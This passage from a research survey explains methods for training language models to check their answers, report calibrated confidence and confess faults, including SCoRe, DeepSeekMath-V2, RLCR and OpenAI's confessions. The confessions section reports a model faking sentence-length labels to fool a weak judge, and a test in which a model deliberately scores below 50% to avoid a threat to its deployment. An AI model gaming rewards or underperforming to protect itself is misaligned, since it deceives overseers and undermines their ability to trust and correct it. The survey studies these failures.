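He and colleagues could use a model's own verdicts on CountDown puzzles as a reward because the model was already fairly good at checking them. Developers can also train a model to check its work. Some reward only right answers, and the model checks its work more often as a side effect. Others have the model correct or grade its own work and reward it for doing so accurately.

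### How a reward for right answers can produce checking

The best-known case of the side effect comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, with reinforcement learning on maths, programming and logic problems. A reply earned one reward for a right final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. The training produced R1-Zero and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Replies also grew much longer, and the count of ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold.

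This can happen because of how the model is trained. For each question, the model writes 16 replies, and the software computes each reply's advantage as in Intuitor. Suppose eight replies include a recheck and four of those are right, compared with two of the other eight. Each right reply then has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The replies with a recheck average +0.26 and the others −0.26. Training adjusts the probability of every token in a reply according to the reply's advantage, so on balance it makes "Wait" more likely.

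In the same way, reinforcement learning encourages any behaviour that is more common in correct replies, whether or not it helped produce them. That a model checks its work more often as training proceeds is therefore weak evidence that the checks are useful.

DeepSeek's word counts are also hard to interpret, because longer replies contain more of every word and the list includes "but" and "however". "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment", after a reply in which the model interrupts its work on an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." But the company doubled the maximum reply length at step 8,200, and replies became markedly longer at that point, so some of the spike may come from the extra length.

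Self-reflection was already present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 maths problems and found a fair number of self-reflections, including the words "Aha" and "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites another report of self-reflection at "epoch 0", the very start of training. Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model on the same 500 problems, but R1-Zero's replies with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. That accuracy comparison can't settle whether reflection helps, since a model may reflect more on problems it finds harder.

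### SCoRe: a bonus for improving between attempts

R1-Zero checks its work within a single reply. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead used a method called SCoRe to train Google's Gemini models to revise a finished answer. The model answers a question, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. It receives the same instruction whether its first answer was right or wrong. Training uses the correct answers to compute rewards, but the trained model doesn't have access to them when it revises.

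They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on corrections it had generated itself. The table shows the results as percentages of 500 competition maths problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus cases right both times | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
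| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus cases right both times | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning failed in two ways. The first was distribution shift, which arises because the examples contain the errors of the model that wrote them, while training changes which errors the model makes. As fine-tuning continued, the model got better at correcting the old errors and worse at correcting its new ones. The second was what the team calls behaviour collapse, in which the model gives the best first answer it can and then hardly edits it. The fifth row is an extreme case, since no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

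Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift because the model always practises on its own current errors, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. Rewarding only the second answer improved both answers but didn't widen the gap between them. On the training problems, a model can get the same reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer as by learning to correct itself.

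SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the reward depends only on the second answer, and a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then raise its reward only by revising better. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first)

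The multiplier α should ideally be above 1. With α = 2, going from wrong to right earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Being right both times earns 2, being wrong both times earns 0, and going from right to wrong earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. These totals create a loophole, because a deliberately wrong first answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers. The model doesn't seem to have exploited it. Its first answers on maths problems became more accurate, and they were equally accurate in a version without the bonus.

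On maths, revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Spoiling fewer right answers accounts for 14.4 of those points and repairing more wrong ones for only 1.2, so the SCoRe model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. It repairs 14.5% of its wrong answers and spoils 2.3% of its right ones, a ratio of about 6, where 1.5 is enough under Reitich's break-even rule.

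In programming, by contrast, Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 52.4% to 64.6% on a benchmark it had not trained on, and it repaired almost twice as many programs as before training.

Both stages and the bonus contributed. On maths, the gain from revision was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with majority voting, a comparison that many studies of revision leave out. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers after revising each one raised it by 10.5. They trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

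### DeepSeekMath-V2: a reward for an honest grade

A program can check a numerical answer but not a proof written in ordinary language, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward for a second model that writes the proofs.

The grader, or verifier, lists a proof's faults and gives it a grade of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs on the same scale. In training, the verifier's reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and theirs, so if it gives 0.5 to a proof they graded 0, it gets a reward of 0.5.

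This reward ignores the list of faults, so a verifier could give a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons and still receive the full reward. The team therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Mathematicians rated a sample of the verifier's analyses for whether the faults were real and justified the grade, and the team trained another model to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the same kind of model supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so some of the improvement could reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that such a model rates highly.

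The proof writer, or generator, had a weakness of its own. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. In training, it therefore has to follow each proof with an analysis and a grade, and the reward covers both:

reward = F × (0.76 × verifier's grade + 0.24 × S)

S = (1 − |own grade − verifier's grade|) × quality of the self-analysis

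F is 1 if the reply has the required format and 0 otherwise. The quality rating comes from meta-verification. Suppose the generator writes a fundamentally flawed proof, scores it 0 and correctly explains what is wrong. The proof adds nothing to the reward, but S is 1 × 1, so the reward is 0.24. If the generator had scored the same proof 1, both S and the reward would be 0.

| Verifier's grade | Own grade | Quality of self-analysis | Reward |
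|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (invented faults) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | any | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The generator always earns more reward by admitting a failure the verifier detects than by denying it, but a good proof earns much more than an honest grade. The best strategy is therefore to find and repair faults before finishing the reply. However, a grade counts as honest only if it agrees with the verifier's, so the generator loses reward for pointing out an error the verifier misses.

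As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The team produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using meta-verification to check whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no run found a real fault, the proof received a 1. This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training.

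The finished model can write, grade and revise proofs by itself. The team tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model revised each proof until it gave the proof full marks or had made eight attempts. Average proof quality rose substantially as the model was allowed more attempts. When the model used its own grades to pick the best of 32 final proofs, the chosen proofs were much better than average. Both gains were measured with the project's own verifier, so they depend on its accuracy.

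For the hardest contests, the model searched on a larger scale. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, revised the best proofs in up to 16 rounds, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These results show that trained checking works well as part of a large search, but not how much the 0.24 for honest grading contributed, because Shao and colleagues report no version trained without it.

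A successor from Nvidia suggests that this term isn't essential. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept most of the reward design but changed the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, dropping the term. Official graders gave their system's proofs 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system still relied heavily on checking. One copy of the model had learned from about 236,000 verification examples, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts from two copies gave it full marks.

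The team tested such strictness on 300 proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were right. Requiring eight unanimous verdicts from the original model would have accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs. The panel of 16 accepted only 1.1% of them, but it also rejected 81.3% of the right ones. This trade makes sense in a search because wrongly accepting a proof ends work on the problem, while wrongly rejecting one only delays it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar rule, with eight verdicts from a verifier that was also trained on a meta-verification reward.

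Agreement between checkers, like agreement between answers, doesn't help when every copy makes the same mistake. One accepted proof used an invalid symmetry argument to reach a conclusion that a counterexample refutes, yet three versions of the model gave it full marks in all 24 verdicts. At the IMO, the system's own grades implied a total of about 32. The outside jury reached the same figure, and both gave too much credit on the two problems the system failed to solve.

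### Cheaper self-scores

Writing out a separate check for every answer can double the cost of generating it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, train a model to put its verdict into a single probability instead. They pick a token that the model never uses and read its probability immediately after the token that ends the answer:

score = β × (log p(unused token) − c)

Here c is the token's average log-probability before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, c is −23, a probability of about one in ten billion, and β is 0.1. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the score towards 1 after right answers and 0 after wrong ones. A score of 1 requires a log-probability of −13, a probability of about one in 440,000, so the token still hardly ever appears in the text. Training the model to predict "Yes" after right answers would instead push the probability of "Yes" towards 1, which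 could interfere with the model's ability to solve problems.

The formula comes from the theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, the reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, plus a correction that is negligible if the old probability was low enough.

The table compares LaSeR with ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems. The self-check score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging its right answers and its accuracy in judging its wrong ones, so a model that approves every answer gets 0.

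| Model | Answers right, ordinary | Answers right, LaSeR | Self-check, ordinary | Self-check, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models judged their own answers about as well as a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model. Weighting each answer's vote by its score also improved on a plain majority vote. The method did less well outside maths. On general reasoning questions, the self-check score of a Qwen3 model stayed between 65 and 70 during training, perhaps because the program that labelled its answers was unreliable.

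*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a written verdict but has the model produce it in the same reply as the answer, which cut training time to between 51% and 71% of that of earlier methods. A right answer with a right verdict gets a reward of 1, a right answer with a wrong verdict 0.5, a wrong answer with a right verdict 0.25, and anything else 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, calling it right gives an average reward of *p*, while calling it wrong gives 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). Calling it right therefore gives the higher average reward whenever *p* is above one third, even if the answer is more likely wrong than right. With DeepSeekMath-V2's weights, the threshold is one half for a proof that is either perfect or worthless, if the self-analysis gets the same rating either way.

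*SVR* (2026) rewards the model for giving a verdict and a confidence figure at every turn of a revision, and subtracts points if the self-check is missing. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) tries to stop a model that grades its own answers from becoming more lenient. It averages several verdicts, keeps training the grader on labelled examples, and penalises it for approving too many answers that fail.

### How much the visible checks contribute

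A reasoning model that writes "Wait, let me check" may be correcting itself or only repeating an earlier conclusion. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each happens. The researchers collected 3,427 replies to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. Another model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks.

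More than 90% of the reflections after a first answer left it unchanged or replaced it with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Reinforcement learning improved the models' first answers much more than their later reflection. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Fine-tuning on examples with more reflection also helped mainly by improving first answers. Replacing examples that confirmed a right answer with ones that corrected a wrong answer did not change how well the models corrected themselves. After a wrong answer, their next one was right only about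 4 to 6% of the time.

These results are evidence against the idea that R1-style models owe their accuracy to catching errors in finished answers. They are weaker evidence against checking in general. The study counts only what follows a complete answer as reflection, so if a model notices a mistake partway through a calculation and goes back, any improvement counts toward the accuracy of its first answer. In CountDown, the attention heads that compare each attempt with the target are also active before the first complete answer whenever an attempt fails. In addition, most first answers were correct, so a good check would have confirmed them.

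Small gains in accuracy can also be large relative to the remaining errors. When Kang, Deng and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means a quarter more wrong answers. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. A version that allowed more reflection on problems likely to need it reduced the average loss in accuracy to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens. Without these interventions, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

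Newer results are mixed. *FoE* (2026) argues that the first solution tends to be the best, and separately measures how often a model starts a check and how completely it carries it out. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted single errors in arithmetic and algebra and asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the earliest wrong step. The model often named the right step, so it had some ability to locate errors when told to look. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), prompting a model to reflect on medium-difficulty questions helped when most of its sampled answers were wrong and often hurt when half or more were right, much as the break-even rule predicts.

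In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models either only to solve maths problems or only to judge their own solutions. Models that became better at checking wrote less visible checking, which suggests that visible checking does not account for most of the benefit. The last two columns show how accurately the models judged solutions from a different model.

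| Model | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to judge | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Training to solve barely changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's judging and made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse, though it improved the largest model's by 4.4 points. Both kinds of training computed rewards from the correct answers rather than from the models' own judgments. The models trained to judge also wrote less. The 7-billion-parameter one averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the one trained to solve.

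## Training models to state confidence and admit faults

A model can learn to check its work and still present an uncertain answer with full confidence. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers encourages this, because "I don't know" earns no reward, just like a wrong answer. Developers who want a model to express doubt have to change the reward.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday. A guess has one chance in 365 of earning a point, so it is worth about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth 0. In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed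 graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show scores with a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 3 |
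|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The model with almost three times as many wrong answers scores higher than the other without a penalty, but far lower with either penalty. Under either penalty, a model that declined every question would outscore both models.

The size of the penalty sets the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive when

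p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives the same 50% threshold as in the AA-Omniscience example, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A model with an 80% chance of being right should therefore answer when the penalty is 3 (+0.2 points on average) but not when it is 9 (−1.0). Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to include the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Testers could then check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises, without asking it for a probability.

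A later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how the usual grading on accuracy discourages a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The researchers had four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in every model but also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

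Giving a model credit for abstaining works like penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

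Kalai and colleagues also show that pretraining, like grading, causes false answers, even if the training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting, they proved that if a given share of arbitrary facts appears exactly once in the training data, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about that share wrong. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong. Calibration doesn't prevent these errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from it is nearly always wrong. Later training has to teach the model to abstain or state low confidence when it is this uncertain.

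### A reward for accurate confidence

Abstaining suits only one threshold at a time, whereas a stated probability lets each user choose their own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give one with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

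reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer.

To see why honesty is the best policy, suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², which equals 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*². Weighting these by *p* and 1 − *p* gives

expected reward = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

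The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest reward by stating its true probability of being right. The reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The table shows the rewards for a model with a 70% chance of being right if it answers "Canberra" and 30% if it answers "Sydney".

| Answer and stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
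|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |
| Canberra, 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Canberra, 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| Sydney, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The reward for being right is essential, because with the Brier term alone the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0, the maximum, while an honest "Canberra, 70%" would average −0.21. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but it can outweigh the point for a right answer. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose with 0% confidence and earn 0. Damani and colleagues proved that their result extends to other penalties that favour honest probabilities, provided the penalties are bounded.

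The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs with the relevant facts from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with a reward for right answers only, and with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

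| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

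The second row shows the figures a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Its ranking of answers improved less. The average probability of the answer's tokens, taken from the model trained only on right answers, had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR on that task (0.72) but a lower one on the other tasks (0.60).

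Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the model trained only on right answers to write such an analysis only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, which also cut its token use by more than half.

After training on maths problems instead, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for training that rewarded only right answers, and nearly the same accuracy. The second model was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR ranked them about as well when the team first fine-tuned the model on uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1, but accuracy on unrelated tasks then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

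On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR-trained model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. When the model gave different answers to the same question on different runs of these tasks, its stated confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right.

### What the training teaches

A model could learn to state good confidence figures by detecting how strongly it favours one answer, or by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish these two methods in ten open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

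The models answered multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. For each question, the team measured two quantities. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how far the model concentrated its probability on a single option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.97 and three other cities 0.01 each. Its accuracy is 0.97 and its consistency is 0.88. If it gives the 0.97 to Sydney instead, its accuracy drops to 0.01 but its consistency is still 0.88.

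The team then fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a probe on its final activations, to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its answer options. As with P(IK), the prediction came before any answer. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The increase can't all be attributed to training, because the first figure comes from numbers the models wrote and the second from a probe, which can pick up information that stated confidence leaves out. Fitting a probe without fine-tuning the rest of the network would have shown how much each change contributed. The fine-tuned copies could also no longer answer questions, so although they were good predictors of a model's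 accuracy, they couldn't express confidence while answering.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model firmly favoured a wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Most of the other models showed the same contrast between the two subjects.

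Yax and colleagues attribute the contrast to the distance between training and test questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which closely resembles the harder multiplication and easy addition in the training set, whereas the training set has nothing as similar to a medical topic such as ophthalmology. Two further tests support this explanation. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 individual test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

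Predictions tracked consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the probe was in the middle of the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but largely failed to track accuracy. So the models appear to learn a general measure of how settled an answer is, plus a record of how well they do on familiar kinds of question.

Confidence that correlates highly with consistency is still useful, because the answers a competent model gives consistently are usually right. But on questions unlike those in the training set, this kind of training leaves a model that always answers "Sydney" as confident as before. Correcting that would require training questions similar enough to reveal the error. The experiment did not include larger models, open-ended answers or models that reason before answering, so it is unclear how far the result extends to them.

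### How much training it takes

If the general signal exists before training, a small amount of data might be enough to bring it out. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, make this claim about a different target. Their models answer open-ended requests and predict how GPT-5.4 will rate the answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement is measured as

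agreement = (1 − average error / 9)²

Given a few examples in the prompt, the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.63 on one benchmark, which corresponds to an error of nearly two points per rating. The judge's rating was among the model's five most likely digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. But the judge gave mostly middling ratings, so a model could easily beat random choice by favoring middling digits for every answer.

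Their training method alternates two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to reward both good answers and accurate predictions. The second teaches the model to reproduce the judge's actual ratings, training only on the rating tokens so that the answers change as little as possible. After 15 rounds on 160 prompts, agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A version of RLCR adapted to the same task reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. The methods ranked in the same order with Llama-3-8B, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge.

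The paper calls this agreement "calibration", but it is agreement with another language model, not with the truth. If the judge shares a model's misconception, a model that predicts the judge's ratings well will rate the same wrong answer highly. The result is therefore compatible with that of Yax and colleagues. Brief training can bring out a model's general sense of how good an answer looks, but the model needs evidence about its errors to learn where that sense is wrong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

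A more direct attempt to get a model to state its hidden confidence failed at first. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and counted the correct answers to each question. He then fine-tuned the model to answer once and state a confidence based on that count, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. Because the counts required an answer key, the targets measured accuracy as well as consistency.

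Cacioli registered the plan in advance. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the plan limited training to questions where the model's most common answer was right. But this rule removed nearly every example of low confidence, and the model learned to state 95% confidence almost regardless of the question. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan, the project was then supposed to stop.

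In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for the entropy of the first answer token. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence figures stayed at chance. The successful model almost always stated either 95% or 5% confidence. It was right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% when it stated 5%, so its figures were too extreme but could easily be relabeled to match its accuracy.

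The model still answered fewer trivia questions correctly than before training. On multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, its AUROC was only 0.616, which fits the finding that such skills transfer poorly. A probe on the untrained model's middle layer had already reached 0.837 on the trivia questions, so even the successful version expressed less information than the activations contained. The positive result comes from a single training run on one small model and needs replication.

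### Confessions

A confidence figure can't tell a user that the model ignored an instruction or cheated on a test. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report such faults. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a confession with three parts:

1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed;
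2. an analysis of whether it followed each one;
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. This differs from DeepSeekMath-V2, where a single reward covers both the proof and the model's own grade of it.

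Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked one violation in five.

A judge that scores confessions can be reward-hacked like any other, so OpenAI tested a weak one. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their length, and the judge increasingly accepted the false labels. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

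In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by arguing that telling the truth is easier than lying convincingly. Writing a correct program may be very hard, but a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and the judge can easily confirm it. If the judge accepts an admission backed by evidence 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, admitting the fault earns more reward on average, even though lying often works.

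The argument depends on how often false denials succeed. If the judge accepted 95% of them, lying would earn more reward than honesty. A response on the forum LessWrong, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, agrees that honesty is probably easier today but doubts that this will last. When a model reports that everything is fine, the judge can verify the report only by checking the original answer, which it may be unable to do.

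Most of the confessions that failed in OpenAI's tests did so because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Training a model to be honest doesn't give it a new way to notice mistakes, so a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can honestly report that it answered the question correctly.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because it already seldom accused itself falsely. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the behaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. Training had the opposite effect in one test, where the model could avoid a threat to its deployment by deliberately scoring below 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers without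 explicitly giving the reason.

They also gave confessions to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of misbehaviour or hidden influences. In many cases, the monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's chain of thought, though in some cases confessions helped. Many of these tests checked whether a hint or bias had affected the answer, which a report on compliance is not designed to reveal. A confession also includes only the kinds of fault that its format covers, whereas a chain of thought can expose problems that nobody thought to look for. However, confessions still worked when the model answered without a chain of thought. Because the judge needs no labels showing whether the model complied, Barak and colleagues proposed adding confessions to all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning.

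## Whether a model has special access to itself

Confessions and confidence figures are both a model's reports about itself. People tend to trust such reports from one another because a person who says "I have a headache" has a source of information that nobody else does. Philosophers call this privileged access. For a language model, the question is whether it judges its own output, or predicts its own behaviour, using information about itself that an equally capable outsider lacks.

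Knowing whether a model has special access to itself doesn't tell us whether its self-scores are accurate. A model that has learned that language models often get ten-digit multiplications wrong can correctly predict that it will fail, but any other model that has learned this can make the same prediction about it. Conversely, a model with perfect access to its own associations would still be confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia if it had learned that.

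### Predicting its own behaviour

In the standard test, model A trains on examples of its own behaviour and then predicts what it will do with new prompts. Model B trains on the same examples and also predicts what A will do. If A's predictions are more accurate, it may be using information that the examples don't contain. Researchers then swap the roles, in case A is just more capable. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test, comparing P(IK) in two models, and found only small differences.

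Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model was trained on 30,000 questions about properties of hypothetical replies, such as the second character. The questions were limited to properties because a model asked for the whole reply could just produce it. The models had to answer without written reasoning and were tested on datasets not used in training.

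| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
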